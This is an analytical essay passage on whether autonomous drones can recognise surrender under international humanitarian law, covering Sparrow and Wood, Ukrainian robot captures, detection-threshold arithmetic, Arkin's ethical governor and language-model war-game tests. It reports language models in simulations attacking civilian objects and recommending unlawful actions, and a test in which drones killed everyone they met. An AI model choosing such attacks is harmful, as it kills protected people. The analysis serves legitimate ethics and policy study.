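Sparrow's second difficulty is that the signs of surrender depend on context, so it would remain even if a machine could see perfectly. The signs vary between countries and between types of unit, and the two sides in a war may not share the same conventions. A tank crew that gives up typically turns the turret to the rear, opens the hatches and climbs out. A submarine surfaces, and its crew goes on deck. Sparrow wrote that fighter aircraft have no widely agreed way to surrender to each other, whereas *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, relying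 on the ICRC's commentary, states that they can waggle their wings. This disagreement makes it hard for a developer to know whether a machine should treat that signal as surrender.

Because there is no complete list of signals, Sparrow argued that recognising surrender means recognising what a person intends. He identified three intentions:

1. The soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control.
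2. He intends to signal this, so that the enemy perceives it.
3. He intends to make the signal so plain that an enemy who failed to perceive it would be negligent or unreasonable.

A soldier who throws away his rifle and hides in a cellar may have the first intention without the second. If he briefly waves from the cellar window, he has the second but perhaps not the third. If he walks into the open with both hands up, he has done what he can to leave his enemy no excuse.

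Sparrow included the third intention because surrendering resembles making a promise. Saying "I promise" in the right circumstances creates a promise rather than just reporting one. Similarly, a soldier who sincerely and plainly signals surrender becomes someone the enemy may not attack. Since the signal changes what the enemy is allowed to do, Sparrow thought it had to be more than a hint.

People are good at reading each other's intentions. Sparrow attributed this to a long evolutionary history in which those who could guess what others were about to do had an advantage. He thought it would be extremely hard for a machine to come close to this ability.

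### When the signal may be false

A soldier who pretends to surrender in order to attack gives the same signal as one who means it. Sparrow argued that this makes the machine's task even harder. An attacker may sometimes lawfully fire on people who appear to be surrendering, because he has good reason to think they are faking. A machine would therefore have to judge sincerity as well as gestures. If it could not, enemy soldiers could raise their hands whenever it appeared and start fighting again when it left. Their deception might never be discovered unless the machine recorded or transmitted what they did.

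In his easy case, soldiers raise their hands, then open fire as soon as the weapon breaks off its attack. Software could plausibly recognise that trick. In the hard case, the same soldiers raise their hands again when the weapon returns. Before attacking them, it would have to be extremely confident that the first surrender was false and that they were faking again. One man in the trench might have surrendered while another, who had never agreed to, fired the shots. Or the soldiers might have been faking the first time but have since run out of ammunition.

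Detecting false surrenders is difficult, but an army need not design its drones to do it. The drones could treat every plain surrender as sincere until the person commits a hostile act, which ends his protection under Article 41. They would then be easier to fool, but surrendering soldiers would be safer, because frightened people often behave oddly and software that tries to detect pretence could kill them for it. An army can accept the risk of being fooled if only the drone is in danger. If a patrol is walking towards the trench to collect prisoners, a false surrender could kill several of its members, so people would need to judge whether the patrol should go forward.

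### A surrender that nobody can accept

In a footnote, Sparrow raised a further problem, which he credited to Shane Dunn of Australia's defence research organisation. Enemy soldiers who know that a drone cannot take prisoners could surrender to it, wait for it to leave and lose nothing. Sparrow thought that if no human unit was near enough to collect them, they would even be within their rights to take up arms again after a reasonable time.

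These soldiers are not committing perfidy, since they do not use the drone's restraint to attack it. But it is hard to say whether their surrender is sincere. Surrendering sincerely includes intending to put oneself under the enemy's control, and a drone that flies away does not control anyone. A man who raises his hands may mean to give up for good or only to stop fighting while the drone is there, or he may not have decided.

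Sparrow feared that armies would respond by treating every surrender to a machine as a trick, which he called disastrous. One way to avoid the problem is to say that nobody can surrender to a machine, because surrender requires a unit that can take control of the people who give up. Sparrow attributed this requirement to the military ethicist Stephen Coleman. It would relieve developers of any need to recognise surrender, but Sparrow thought it would arguably make the weapons unethical in many roles. That seems right, and the case of the Apache crew in Iraq, who got similar advice from a lawyer, illustrates the consequences of the view.

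The problem is worst for a drone hunting alone far from its own troops. An army can turn a temporary surrender into a lasting one by keeping troops nearby or giving the drone a way to direct prisoners to them.

### Wood's answer

A decade after Sparrow, Wood argued in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that critics ask machines to do something the law does not require. He cites Sparrow among these critics, although the sentence he quotes comes from an earlier chapter by Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello, who wrote that telling combatants from non-combatants often requires attributing mental states to people. Wood replies that Article 41 protects a fighter who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so his enemy has no duty to discover an intention he keeps secret.

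Wood adds that the recognised ways of surrendering usually make the person less dangerous. A man who puts his rifle on the ground and raises his hands has disarmed himself as well as signalled his surrender. If he keeps shooting while waving a white flag, the flag does not protect him. On this view, the software needs to recognise a pattern of behaviour, such as putting down a weapon and raising both hands, and Wood thinks machines can do this reliably.

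This answers much of Sparrow's argument about intentions, and the third intention in that argument helps to explain why. If a surrendering soldier must try to make his signal impossible to overlook, his enemy can respond to the signal without working out the thoughts behind it.

But whether a signal is clear depends on who receives it. A man surrendering to another person can rely on their shared understanding of war and fear. He can improvise, for example by writing "don't shoot" on a piece of cardboard, and expect even an enemy who cannot read it to guess what it means. With a drone, he does not know which gestures the developer included in the software, so it may fail to detect a surrender that a reasonable person would recognise. Article 41 protects anyone who should be recognised as surrendering, so the developer cannot simply decide that only two raised hands count.

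Pattern recognition may also fail in simpler ways. To illustrate a point about civilian casualties, Wood imagines an armed quadcopter that recognises uniforms well but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. A drone with the same weakness could mistake a stick with a white cloth tied to it for a rifle, and so classify a man who is trying to surrender as armed.

Wood's answer also covers only people who give some signal, which an unconscious soldier cannot do. For the wounded, Wood relies on his argument that an attacker is responsible only for what he can reasonably find out. He expects machines to judge wounds better as cameras and image recognition improve. Until then, he says, a system's limits do not excuse its user, who must consider them when deciding where to send it.

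The bather does not signal anything either. A camera could easily show that he is undressed and his rifle is on the bank. But to spare him under Restrepo's rule, an army would need to know that he believed himself safe and was off duty. Software would have to infer both from his behaviour, so Sparrow's worry about reading minds applies more strongly to the bather than to the man with his hands up.

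### What supports the claim that machines can do it

Wood bases his statement that machines can recognise surrender on two articles from 2015 about South Korean sentry guns. He reports a claim that these guns can demand surrender aloud and recognise several signs of it. He cites no test and gives no figure for how often they succeed.

Guns that guard a fixed position also have an easier task than a drone. They watch the same ground every day, while a small drone passes quickly over unfamiliar ground. Some have a loudspeaker, which a small drone may lack, and can order an intruder to raise his hands. Checking whether he obeys is much easier than recognising every way a frightened man might surrender without being asked.

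A useful test would show the software many people surrendering and many people fighting, filmed from the drone's flying height in bad light, mud and smoke. It would include wounded people, groups in which only some surrender, and gestures the developers had not planned for. It would report missed surrenders and false detections of surrender separately. Advances in recognising posture make good results more plausible than they were in 2015 but cannot replace such a test, because recognising surrender is a different task from counting press-ups.

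### Surrendering to a drone in Ukraine

Soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to machines operated by people. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier, Ruslan Anitin, used gestures to plead with the crew of a Ukrainian drone that was attacking his trench. The crew dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked behind it to Ukrainian lines. His gestures worked because somebody watching a screen understood them. The drone then led him to people who could take him prisoner, the step Sparrow thought a machine might be unable to manage.

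A better-known case involved a ground robot. In January 2026 the Ukrainian company DevDroid published a video of three Russian soldiers surrendering to its Droid TW-7.62, a small vehicle with a machine gun. Forsal.pl's *To już nie jest science fiction. Rosjanie poddali się robotowi*, a Polish report, describes two of them walking out of a ruined farmstead with their hands up and lying down. The third, who was lightly wounded and bleeding, took off his tactical vest to show that he had no weapon under it, then lay down in the snow beside the others. The robot stayed with them until a Ukrainian team took them away.

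Reports suggest that human operators controlled the robot during the capture, although some coverage made it sound as if the machine had acted by itself. Dawat Media 24 reports that the footage is said to show the soldiers' capture by a robot "using artificial intelligence", but the same article states that human operators have so far remained in control of Ukraine's ground robots. It also mentions a loudspeaker that gave the soldiers orders, which Forsal.pl reports came from the robot's operator. According to Charter97's *Российские оккупанты дружно сдались в плен роботу ВСУ* (2026), small attack drones had been striking the soldiers before they surrendered, and the operators of an aerial drone and of the robot supervised them as they came out. The Greek site Zougla's *Ρώσοι στρατιώτες παραδόθηκαν σε ουκρανικό ρομπότ μάχης* describes the gun as remotely controlled, with some AI for detecting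 and tracking targets.

Most likely, software helped the operators find and follow the three men, and people recognised the surrender, gave the orders and decided not to shoot. None of these accounts suggests that the software judged whether the men had surrendered. They all depend on a video from the company that makes the robot, and Forsal.pl notes that nobody has said exactly where or when it was filmed. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Dawat Media 24's source, which appears to be Al Jazeera, that outsiders often have to take an army's word for how much control its people have.

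The wounded man's behaviour illustrates Sparrow's third intention. Two raised hands might have been enough, but he also removed his vest to show that he was hiding nothing. An operator could see why he did it. Software that recognised only raised hands might have lost the signal when he lowered them to undo the vest, or mistaken the movement for reaching for a weapon.

Charter97 reports that Russian soldiers surrendered to Ukrainian ground robots several times in 2025. That summer, Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade used drones and ground robots to attack a Russian position in the Kharkiv region and take prisoners. In autumn 2026, Ukraine said it had captured more than 250 Russian soldiers in one operation. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports that Ukraine used robots behind Russian lines, along with armoured vehicles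 full of explosives. Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* (2026) says these robots were also remotely controlled.

These cases show that soldiers will surrender to a machine and that its operators can get them safely into captivity. They don't show how often the attempt succeeds, because an army has much more reason to publish a video of a successful capture than one of a drone killing a man with his hands up. They also aren't evidence that software could have recognised these surrenders.

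### The autonomous test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described a test in which no human was supposed to identify targets. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), summarising a *New Scientist* report, says the test took place near Bakhmut two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers. Toggweiler, in *Ukraine*, adds that they destroyed a lorry.

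Kokhanovskyy, quoted in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026), put it more bluntly: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Taken literally, this describes a weapon that would have attacked either of the two soldiers even if he had put his hands up. A commander who used such drones where soldiers were likely to surrender could hardly blame faulty recognition, because the drones did not check for surrender.

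This is one supplier's account, and Kokhanovskyy has an interest in the subject. He is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a human only for the last step, and he wants Ukraine to relax its ban on full autonomy at that stage. Small Wars Journal calls the test a one-off and qualifies its report with "if true". His remark may also have been a boast about the drones' effectiveness rather than an exact description of their software.

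Even if every detail is accurate, the test doesn't show how well software can recognise surrender. It does suggest that an army can ignore Sparrow's problem and send out autonomous drones long before anyone has solved it.

### Why 95 per cent is less than it sounds

Suppose an army fits its drones with software that recognises 95 per cent of surrenders and mistakes 5 per cent of active fighters for surrendering ones. The drones encounter 1,000 enemy soldiers, of whom 20 are surrendering. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any system that detects something rare.

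The software recognises 19 of the 20 surrenders and misses one. It also mistakes 5 per cent of the other 980 soldiers for surrendering, so it wrongly spares 49 active fighters. It therefore holds fire 68 times, and only 19 of those decisions, or 28 per cent, are correct. Most of the surrenders it reports are false, even though it recognises 95 per cent of the real ones, because active fighters are so much more common that 5 per cent of them outnumber all the surrendering soldiers.

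A commander reading the reports would soon lose patience with drones that turned away from 49 armed men, some of whom would later shoot at his soldiers. He would be much less likely to notice the one surrendering man they killed, because that death would look like another successful attack in the records. If the drone exploded on the man, there might be no later footage to reveal the mistake.

The commander could therefore ask for a less sensitive setting, so that the software requires stronger evidence before it reports a surrender. Suppose it now wrongly spares about 1 per cent of active fighters, or 10 men, but recognises only 70 per cent of surrenders. The table compares the two settings with a drone that never checks for surrender.

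| In 1,000 encounters with 20 surrenders | Sensitive setting | Less sensitive setting | No surrender recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Surrenders recognised** | 19 | 14 | 0 |
| **Missed surrenders** | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| **Active fighters wrongly spared** | 49 | 10 | 0 |
| **Decisions to hold fire that are correct** | 19 of 68 (28%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | None made |
| **All decisions that are correct** | 950 (95%) | 984 (98.4%) | 980 (98%) |

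The less sensitive setting kills six surrendering men instead of one, but it looks better on the measures a commander is most likely to see, because it lets far fewer fighters go and most of its reports of surrender are correct. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, since a drone that kills everyone it meets scores 98 per cent, higher than the sensitive setting.

The commander has a serious reason for wanting the change. The new setting lets his drones attack 39 more active fighters, some of whom would have killed people. But five more men who had given up would also die. The same drone, with the same camera, would have recognised those five on the old setting, so an army that turned the sensitivity down for convenience would have trouble arguing that they were not people who "should be recognized" as *hors de combat*.

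Waiting may be a better remedy than a less sensitive setting. Suppose that the drone keeps the original setting but watches each of the 68 men for another minute, and that 40 of the 49 active fighters pick up a weapon or go back to firing. Those 40 have shown that they are still fighting, so the drone may attack them. It now wrongly spares only nine fighters and has still missed only one surrender, both better results than the less sensitive setting gives. But a drone that is low on battery or protecting a patrol under fire may not have the extra minute, and the software must not mistake a surrendering man who lowers his tired arms for one who is returning to the fight.

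The less sensitive setting becomes more dangerous when many soldiers surrender at once. Suppose a surrounded unit collapses and 400 of the 1,000 soldiers the drones encounter are surrendering. The software would miss 20 of them on the original setting and 120 on the less sensitive one, which the commander may have chosen during a month when hardly anyone surrendered.

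## How could the rule be written for a machine?

Even if a drone could detect every raised hand, somebody would still have to specify how its software should respond. A human pilot can follow the rule "do not attack those unable to defend themselves" without defining its words, because he can decide what they mean in each case. A programmer has to define them beforehand, in terms of things the drone can measure.

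### Turning the sentence into a test

The programmer has to decide whom an enemy must be unable to defend himself against to count as defenceless. If the answer is the drone, the rule protects the man with the rifle and almost every other infantryman beneath an aircraft he cannot hit. The programmer could instead protect only people who cannot harm anyone, but the drone's camera cannot show everyone within range of the man's rifle. A cruder rule would treat anyone with a weapon as able to defend himself. A camera can check for weapons, at least roughly, but this rule would not protect the man with the rifle.

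The rule must also set the period over which a drone judges whether a man is defenceless. A few minutes would deny protection to a machine-gunner changing his ammunition belt, but would not settle the bather's case. He may not touch his rifle for half an hour if nothing disturbs him, but he could reach it in thirty seconds if he heard the drone. So the programmer must choose whether the rule depends on what a man will probably do or on what he could do. IHL mostly avoids this difficulty by relying on events, such as a surrender or a hostile act, instead of a time limit.

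Image-recognition software produces probabilities, so somebody must decide how likely it must be that a combatant is defenceless before the drone holds fire. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt about their status, but it has no matching rule for doubt about whether a soldier is out of the fight. In such cases, the drone could fire, hold fire, look again or ask a human. If waiting endangers nobody, looking again is the obvious choice.

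With all these gaps filled, the rule might read: "Do not attack a person if there is at least a 20 per cent chance that he could not reach a weapon within a minute. If waiting endangers nobody, look again before attacking." An engineer could test software against this version, but it would let the drone kill the bather. The one-minute and 20 per cent thresholds are also choices, and a person who accepted the original sentence could reasonably reject both.

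### Which restraints survive the translation?

The same exercise gives different results for the more specific restraints. The figures in the table are only examples.

| Restraint | Spare the man if | In doubt | What the condition gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Surrender** | He has put down his weapon, raised empty hands or made another listed signal, and has committed no hostile act since | Hold fire and keep watching | It misses signals that nobody listed |
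| **Incapacity** | He is lying down, holds no weapon and has made no deliberate movement for two minutes | Hold fire and keep watching | It also protects men who are asleep or playing dead |
| **Mercy to the unaware** | He holds no weapon and does not react to the drone | Hold fire if no friendly troops are near | It also protects an officer planning an attack, and a man who has seen the drone and is pretending |
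| **A fair chance** | He has less than a one-in-ten chance of hitting the drone | Hold fire | It counts the loss of a drone as if it were the loss of a life |

Surrender is the easiest part of the rule to write for a machine, because the law already ties it to something visible. The difficulty is listing every signal that counts. A lawyer could end the list with "or any other conduct that a reasonable person would take for surrender", which is close to what Article 41 requires, but a programmer cannot turn that phrase into a measurement.

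A machine could follow the rule on incapacity only if the rule were made broader. A drone that holds fire whenever an unarmed man lies still will spare some sleeping soldiers, whom the law allows it to kill. An army that wanted to protect the unconscious would therefore also spare some soldiers who were merely unaware, whether or not it agreed with Restrepo. It would also have to accept that enemy soldiers would learn to lie still to avoid being shot.

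Mercy to the unaware changes more. Restrepo would spare a soldier who believes himself safe and is off duty, but the software checks instead that he has no weapon and does not react. A soldier asleep with his rifle in his arms therefore loses his protection, although he is as unaware as the bather. The result is a rule for sparing people who have put their weapons aside, which might be a good rule but would need its own justification.

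A fair chance may be the easiest of the four to calculate, because armies know how far a rifle can shoot and roughly how often it hits. That doesn't make it worth having, because the drone could fly lower until the man had a one-in-ten chance of hitting it, and then kill him.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to write such rules into a weapon is Arkin's ethical governor. He and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype in the late 2000s, with money from the US Army Research Office, and ran it in a simulator. They took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe limits. The drone's ordinary control software proposes an attack, and the governor, a separate component between that software and the weapons, blocks it or lets it through. It works in four steps:

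1. It turns data from the sensors and the mission plan into statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone".
2. It checks these statements against a list of prohibitions, some from the laws of war and some from the rules for that mission. If the attack would break any of them, it blocks the attack.
3. It checks a list of obligations, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". If none of them calls for the attack, it blocks the attack.
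4. It searches for the weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to bystanders. If every option would do too much harm for the importance of the target, it blocks the attack.

In one demonstration, an unmanned aircraft found a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, and its control software proposed an attack. The governor received statements that the aircraft had identified the target and that the target was a group of soldiers, inside the permitted zone and near a cultural landmark. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, and one rule prohibited attacks on identified targets near such landmarks. The governor blocked the attack and reported which rule it had applied.

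The mourners survived because of where they were standing. If they had held the funeral in an open field, and the mission had included an obligation to attack groups of soldiers, none of the demonstration's prohibitions would have prevented an attack. The governor had no rule about people who are grieving or unaware of danger.

The governor also had no way of checking the information it received. Other parts of the system supplied the information that the people were soldiers and the place was a cemetery. Arkin's team openly assumed that a machine could identify targets accurately despite the confusion of war, and designed the governor to act on the results. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor treats him as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner. But suppose that one of the mourners raises his hands and the vision software classifies the movement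 as throwing. The governor then approves the attack, having applied every rule correctly to a false description. Sparrow's imagined aircraft ignored a surrender that it had detected. The governor would prevent that, but it would not prevent an attack on someone whose surrender the software had missed.

The law permits a pilot to kill the bather, but the governor blocks an attack unless there is also an obligation to carry it out. A commander who wrote "attack enemy soldiers who are carrying weapons" would spare the bather without needing a rule about bathing. This partly answers Shany and Shereshevsky's fear that programming would turn every permission to kill into an order. It does not restore Lussu's freedom to hold fire, because once an obligation covers a man and no prohibition protects him, nothing else in the software would stop the attack.

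### What came after the governor

Musandu (2014) complained that the governor could not learn and might block so many legitimate attacks that armies would find it useless. He proposed a set of switches instead. The weapon would compile a record of each target's position, behaviour and status, and the record would trigger one of several rules. Under one rule, the weapon must keep tracking but not attack a target who has complied with a demand to surrender. If a record triggers two rules, the weapon waits for a new record, which is a sensible way to handle doubt. The surrender rule is too narrow, though, because it covers only people who respond to a demand, and a drone without a loudspeaker cannot make one.

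Musandu also wanted to restrict how a weapon may use what it has taught itself. It could use this learning to hold back or to question a proposed attack, but not to start one. The distinction makes sense because software that has wrongly learned to hold fire lets an enemy get away, while software that has wrongly learned to fire may kill someone who has surrendered. Musandu applied the restriction inconsistently, since another of his rules lets a weapon attack a target it has learned by observation to regard as hostile.

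Arkin has moved from building a governor to grading whole weapons. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes a scale they are developing with DARPA money. The scale gives a weapon a number for legal compliance in a particular use. Zero means the use would be illegal, one means it meets the minimum set by a military lawyer, and higher numbers mean it exceeds that minimum. The scale also adds letters for going beyond the law, including one for honour, which might involve attacking in a more honourable way or abandoning the attack.

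A drone that killed every bather it found could therefore get a high number on this scale without earning the letter for honour. Armies likewise treat law as compulsory and honour as optional. Arkin and colleagues do not explain how software would tell an honourable attack from a dishonourable one, which would be much harder than adding a letter to a grade.

### Written rules, learned behaviour and language models

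The governor used written rules. Arkin told Robohub, a robotics website, that deontic logic, a formal logic of prohibitions, obligations and permissions, makes a system's reasoning more transparent. After the simulated funeral, an investigator could have read which rule stopped the attack. But a written rule covers only the situations its writers foresaw.

Developers can instead train software on many pictures of people whom it should or should not attack, and let it find the pattern. Such software might recognise that a man with a broken arm is surrendering, even if nobody had listed his gesture. But it might also learn the wrong pattern. If most of the surrendering men in the pictures were standing in the open, it could learn to treat open ground as a sign of surrender, and might then kill a man who surrenders in a doorway. Nobody could find this mistake by reading the program, because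 what the software learned is not written there as a readable rule.

A drone would probably need both a written rule and learned software. The rule may forbid attacks on people with raised hands, but learned software usually has to detect raised hands in the camera image. An army can still choose which of the two can stop an attack, and it is safest to let either one do so.

A third method is to describe the situation to a language model and ask it to apply IHL. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose military actions turn by turn. All three models attacked civilian objects. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such attacks per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as the crises went on. Drinkall tested general-purpose models and does not claim that the results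 predict how a version adapted for an army would behave.

More recent models did better in a different kind of test. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 written scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. When a legal limit applied, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, recommended something lawful 92 per cent of the time. The worst, Llama-3.2-3B, did so 31 per cent of the time, and only 7.5 per cent after the researchers compressed it to 4-bit precision. It was one of three models small enough to run on a gaming laptop. Small models matter most here because a drone that has lost radio contact cannot use a large model in a data centre.

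They were also slow. Even the fastest compressed model took about 17 seconds on average to reach a decision, during which a drone flying at 20 metres a second would travel about 340 metres. Better hardware and newer models should reduce both problems. The scores are only approximate, because three of the language models being tested also graded the answers, using checklists that military lawyers had designed.

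Models that often failed to mention the relevant legal limit also broke it more often, and Li and colleagues conclude that most violations happened because the model did not recognise that a rule applied. For surrender, a programmer can prevent this by writing the prohibition into a separate component, so that no model has to recall it. A language model that can interpret images might be more useful for working out what a person is doing, as in the case of the wounded Russian who took off his vest, but neither test provides evidence that it could. *WARBENCH* gave the models written descriptions that already stated the facts, and its published breakdown of violations has no separate category for attacks on people who have surrendered.

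### What mathematics rules out

Written rules also appeal to people who want proof that a weapon will behave properly. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) argue that no computer can always find the morally right choice, even when it has all the information and one choice is clearly better.

Their argument rests on a result by Alan Turing. Suppose a checker could examine any program and any input and always predict correctly whether the program would eventually stop. A programmer could then write another program, called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs for ever, and if the answer is no, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore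 does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so no checker can be correct for every program and input.

Englert and colleagues turn this into a moral problem. A woman with a criminal past has written software for a railway switch, and a robot must decide whether to release her or keep her locked up. She should go free unless some input would make her software send a train into a group of workers. The robot can read all the code, but no method will give it the right answer in every case. She could write software that runs a second program for one step per character of the software's own input, and sends the train into the workers only if the second program stops within those steps. An input long enough to kill the workers then exists if, and only if, the second program eventually stops, and no method can determine that for every program. The problem remains even if she guarantees that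 her own software always finishes quickly.

This matters less to an AI drone pilot than it may seem, because a drone looking at a man with his hands up has to classify a picture, not predict the behaviour of an arbitrary program. The theorem is more relevant to the engineers who check the drone's software, but it rules out only a method that works for every possible program. They need to check one program, and they can insist that its programmers keep the critical part simple. For example, a final gate could pass the signal to fire only if two warnings, "possible surrender" and "possible incapacity", were both off. An engineer can check all four combinations of those warnings by hand.

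Englert and colleagues accept that the impossible cases may be rare and artificial. They would prefer a ban on autonomous weapons, but recommend that manufacturers at least supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification. They also fear that governments will use the theorem to excuse war crimes as mathematically unavoidable. That would be a bad excuse for breaking a rule as narrow as "do not fire while the surrender warning is on".

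Proving that the warning comes on when it should is far harder, but for different reasons. A small black-and-white image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, has a finite number of possible versions, so Turing's result does not rule out checking them all. But that number has about 740,000 digits, so checking every version is impractical. Even with unlimited time, the engineers would have nothing to check the answers against, because nobody has an exact definition of a picture of a man surrendering.

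### Weapons that need not recognise surrender

An army could try to avoid the problem by limiting what the weapon may do. Sparrow considered several such limits and thought each either left some of the problem unsolved or made the weapon much less useful.

The simplest rule is to require human permission for each attack. Sparrow points out that the rule has to cover every attack. A drone that requested permission only when it was unsure would not do so for a surrender it had missed completely. But a drone that always needed permission could not fight without a radio link or faster than its supervisor could think, and the ability to fight under those two conditions is among the main reasons for wanting autonomous weapons. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous systems, also mentions both conditions. A drone that needs permission for every attack is also not an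 autonomous weapon by most people's definition.

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, opposes a general requirement for human supervision throughout an attack. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, he gives the example of a bomb that releases 40 small warheads over a group of armoured vehicles. Each warhead finds its own target within seconds, so the army would need 40 operators to approve or stop them. He thinks such a requirement could lead commanders to return to less accurate weapons. This is a good argument for warheads that are already falling, but it is much weaker for a drone that can circle above one man for ten minutes, since a single operator could look at him and decide whether to attack.

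John Canning, an early participant in the American debate, proposed that autonomous weapons should target weapons instead of people. As Sparrow describes it, a machine might destroy a soldier's rifle, perhaps with a diamond-tipped saw, and leave him unharmed. Under a related proposal, machines would attack only other unmanned machines. Sparrow replies that an army would have little reason to build weapons that could fight only each other, and that anything powerful enough to wreck a gun may kill the person beside it. Weapons meant to be non-lethal, such as rubber bullets and gas, also kill people. A soldier who has surrendered has a right not to be attacked, so a machine would still need to recognise his surrender even if its weapons were less likely to kill him.

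Canning's idea goes further than the Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people, since the weapon must also try not to hurt anyone near the target. It would work rather well for the bather, whose rifle is lying on the bank. The drone could blow up the rifle while he was in the water, which would delay his return to the fighting without killing him. Canning's idea would be far more dangerous for the man who is holding his rifle.

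Another rule would let the drone attack only people who are firing. Nobody who is shooting has surrendered, and a muzzle flash is easier to detect than an intention. Sparrow objects that enemy soldiers would soon learn to stop shooting whenever a drone was near. They would be entitled to do so, because pausing in front of a stronger enemy is not perfidy. The drone could then keep them from firing but could not attack them as they moved or took up positions. This would seriously handicap an army, but it would make the drone much more restrained. If none of the four soldiers is firing, the drone spares them all without having to tell them apart. It would still have to attack precisely, because one man in a trench may be shooting while the man beside him has his hands up.

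Surrendering soldiers could also carry radio beacons that sent an agreed signal. Sparrow thinks this plausible for ships, aircraft and tanks, less so for every infantryman, and wildly implausible for every member of a militia. If a beacon were the only way to surrender to a machine, the drone would not need to recognise other signs. But a soldier who had lost his beacon, or whose battery was flat, could then stand in the open with his hands up and still be a lawful target. Sparrow leaves open whether that could ever be acceptable. Even a working beacon might not help in a war where both sides jam radio signals. It would be safer to treat the beacon as one more sign of surrender, but then the drone would still have to recognise the others.

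Sparrow is most hopeful about restricting autonomous weapons to places and targets where surrender is rare or easy to recognise. The CAPTOR, an American Cold War mine, was moored in deep water and released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, and there were no civilians at that depth. Submarines usually surface to surrender, so the mine would have ignored a surrendering crew without having to recognise the surrender. A submarine may carry a hundred people, so this safeguard depended on how crews surrender rather than on how few people were present. Soldiers in fields and trenches have no equivalent way to surrender that would protect them without being recognised. An army could reduce mistakes by sending drones only where few people were likely to be, but those people could still surrender. Sparrow himself objects that such restrictions would keep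 autonomous weapons out of much of the fighting.

### A tight leash or a long one

If a weapon cannot reliably recognise surrender, whether its use is acceptable depends largely on how long it acts alone between launch and impact. Sparrow says a weapon is on a tight leash if it strikes soon after launch and chooses among a few targets that its operator can already see. The operator can then check for surrender himself. Sparrow compares such a weapon to a torpedo, which may run for as long as forty minutes. In his view, if the enemy ship surrenders after launch, its destruction is a tragedy, but whoever fired the torpedo has done nothing wrong.

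A drone attack is harder to excuse than one by torpedo or shell, because the drone may film the target's raised hands. If an easy software change would have made the drone turn away, the army that left it out bears some of the blame.

A weapon is on a long leash if it can search for hours or days and attack targets that nobody had seen when it was launched. The United States developed one in the 1990s, the LOCAAS, to find mobile missile launchers. According to CNAS, it could fly about 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never put it into service, because officials thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially over larger areas and longer searches.

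Invented figures give an idea of how much the leash matters. Suppose an operator can see a man firing and launches a drone that cannot recognise surrender. It arrives 20 seconds later, and there is a one in a thousand chance that he has surrendered by then. The hunting drones from the earlier example, on their sensitive setting, attacked 932 people, one of whom had surrendered. So the short flight protects surrendering soldiers about as well as the good software does. Without surrender recognition, one in fifty of the people the hunting drones killed would be surrendering.

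Sparrow gives two reasons to doubt that a commander may use a weapon on a long leash as long as he keeps the risk of killing someone who is surrendering low enough. First, an attacker may owe reasonable care to the particular person he is about to kill, and a commander who calculates that only one victim in a thousand will be surrendering has not checked whether this person is. Second, the commander may break the ban on refusing quarter, even if he sincerely wishes that his drones could recognise surrenders. Whether he does depends on whether soldiers must protect the opportunity to surrender or merely avoid denying it on purpose.

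Sparrow also notes that the longer a drone operates on its own, the harder it is to say who attacked whom. If the drone is just a weapon, launching it is an attack on everybody it might strike, including anyone who surrenders later. The commander can avoid this conclusion by claiming that the drone made its own attacks, but then perhaps nobody is responsible for them. Sparrow is undecided. He thinks such weapons might be acceptable if the risk were low enough, but it still seems wrong to him to launch something that could kill a man months later whether or not he had surrendered.

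A commander can limit how long a drone acts without human input. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, as CNAS quotes it, required the weapons to finish an attack within the time the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. A commander who set that time at two minutes and looked at the trench before each launch would rely much less on the drone's ability to recognise surrender.

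## How could anyone check that a machine keeps the rule?

Whether an army relies on surrender-recognition software or short flights, someone has to test the precaution against a minimum standard. Sparrow described three standards of reliability in recognising surrender.

The lowest standard for a drone is how well soldiers do in practice. Some soldiers check carelessly for surrender or don't check at all, so a drone that only matched them would kill people whom a conscientious pilot would have spared. The next standard is how well soldiers do when they make every reasonable effort to find out whether an enemy has surrendered before they attack. The highest is near perfection. The argument for it is that a soldier's duty is never to attack someone who has surrendered, and whether he made a reasonable effort only determines whether we should blame him if he does. Machines also have no obvious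 upper limit on how well they can recognise things, so we need not base their standard on human limits. Sparrow says "near" perfection because nobody can prove that a system will never fail.

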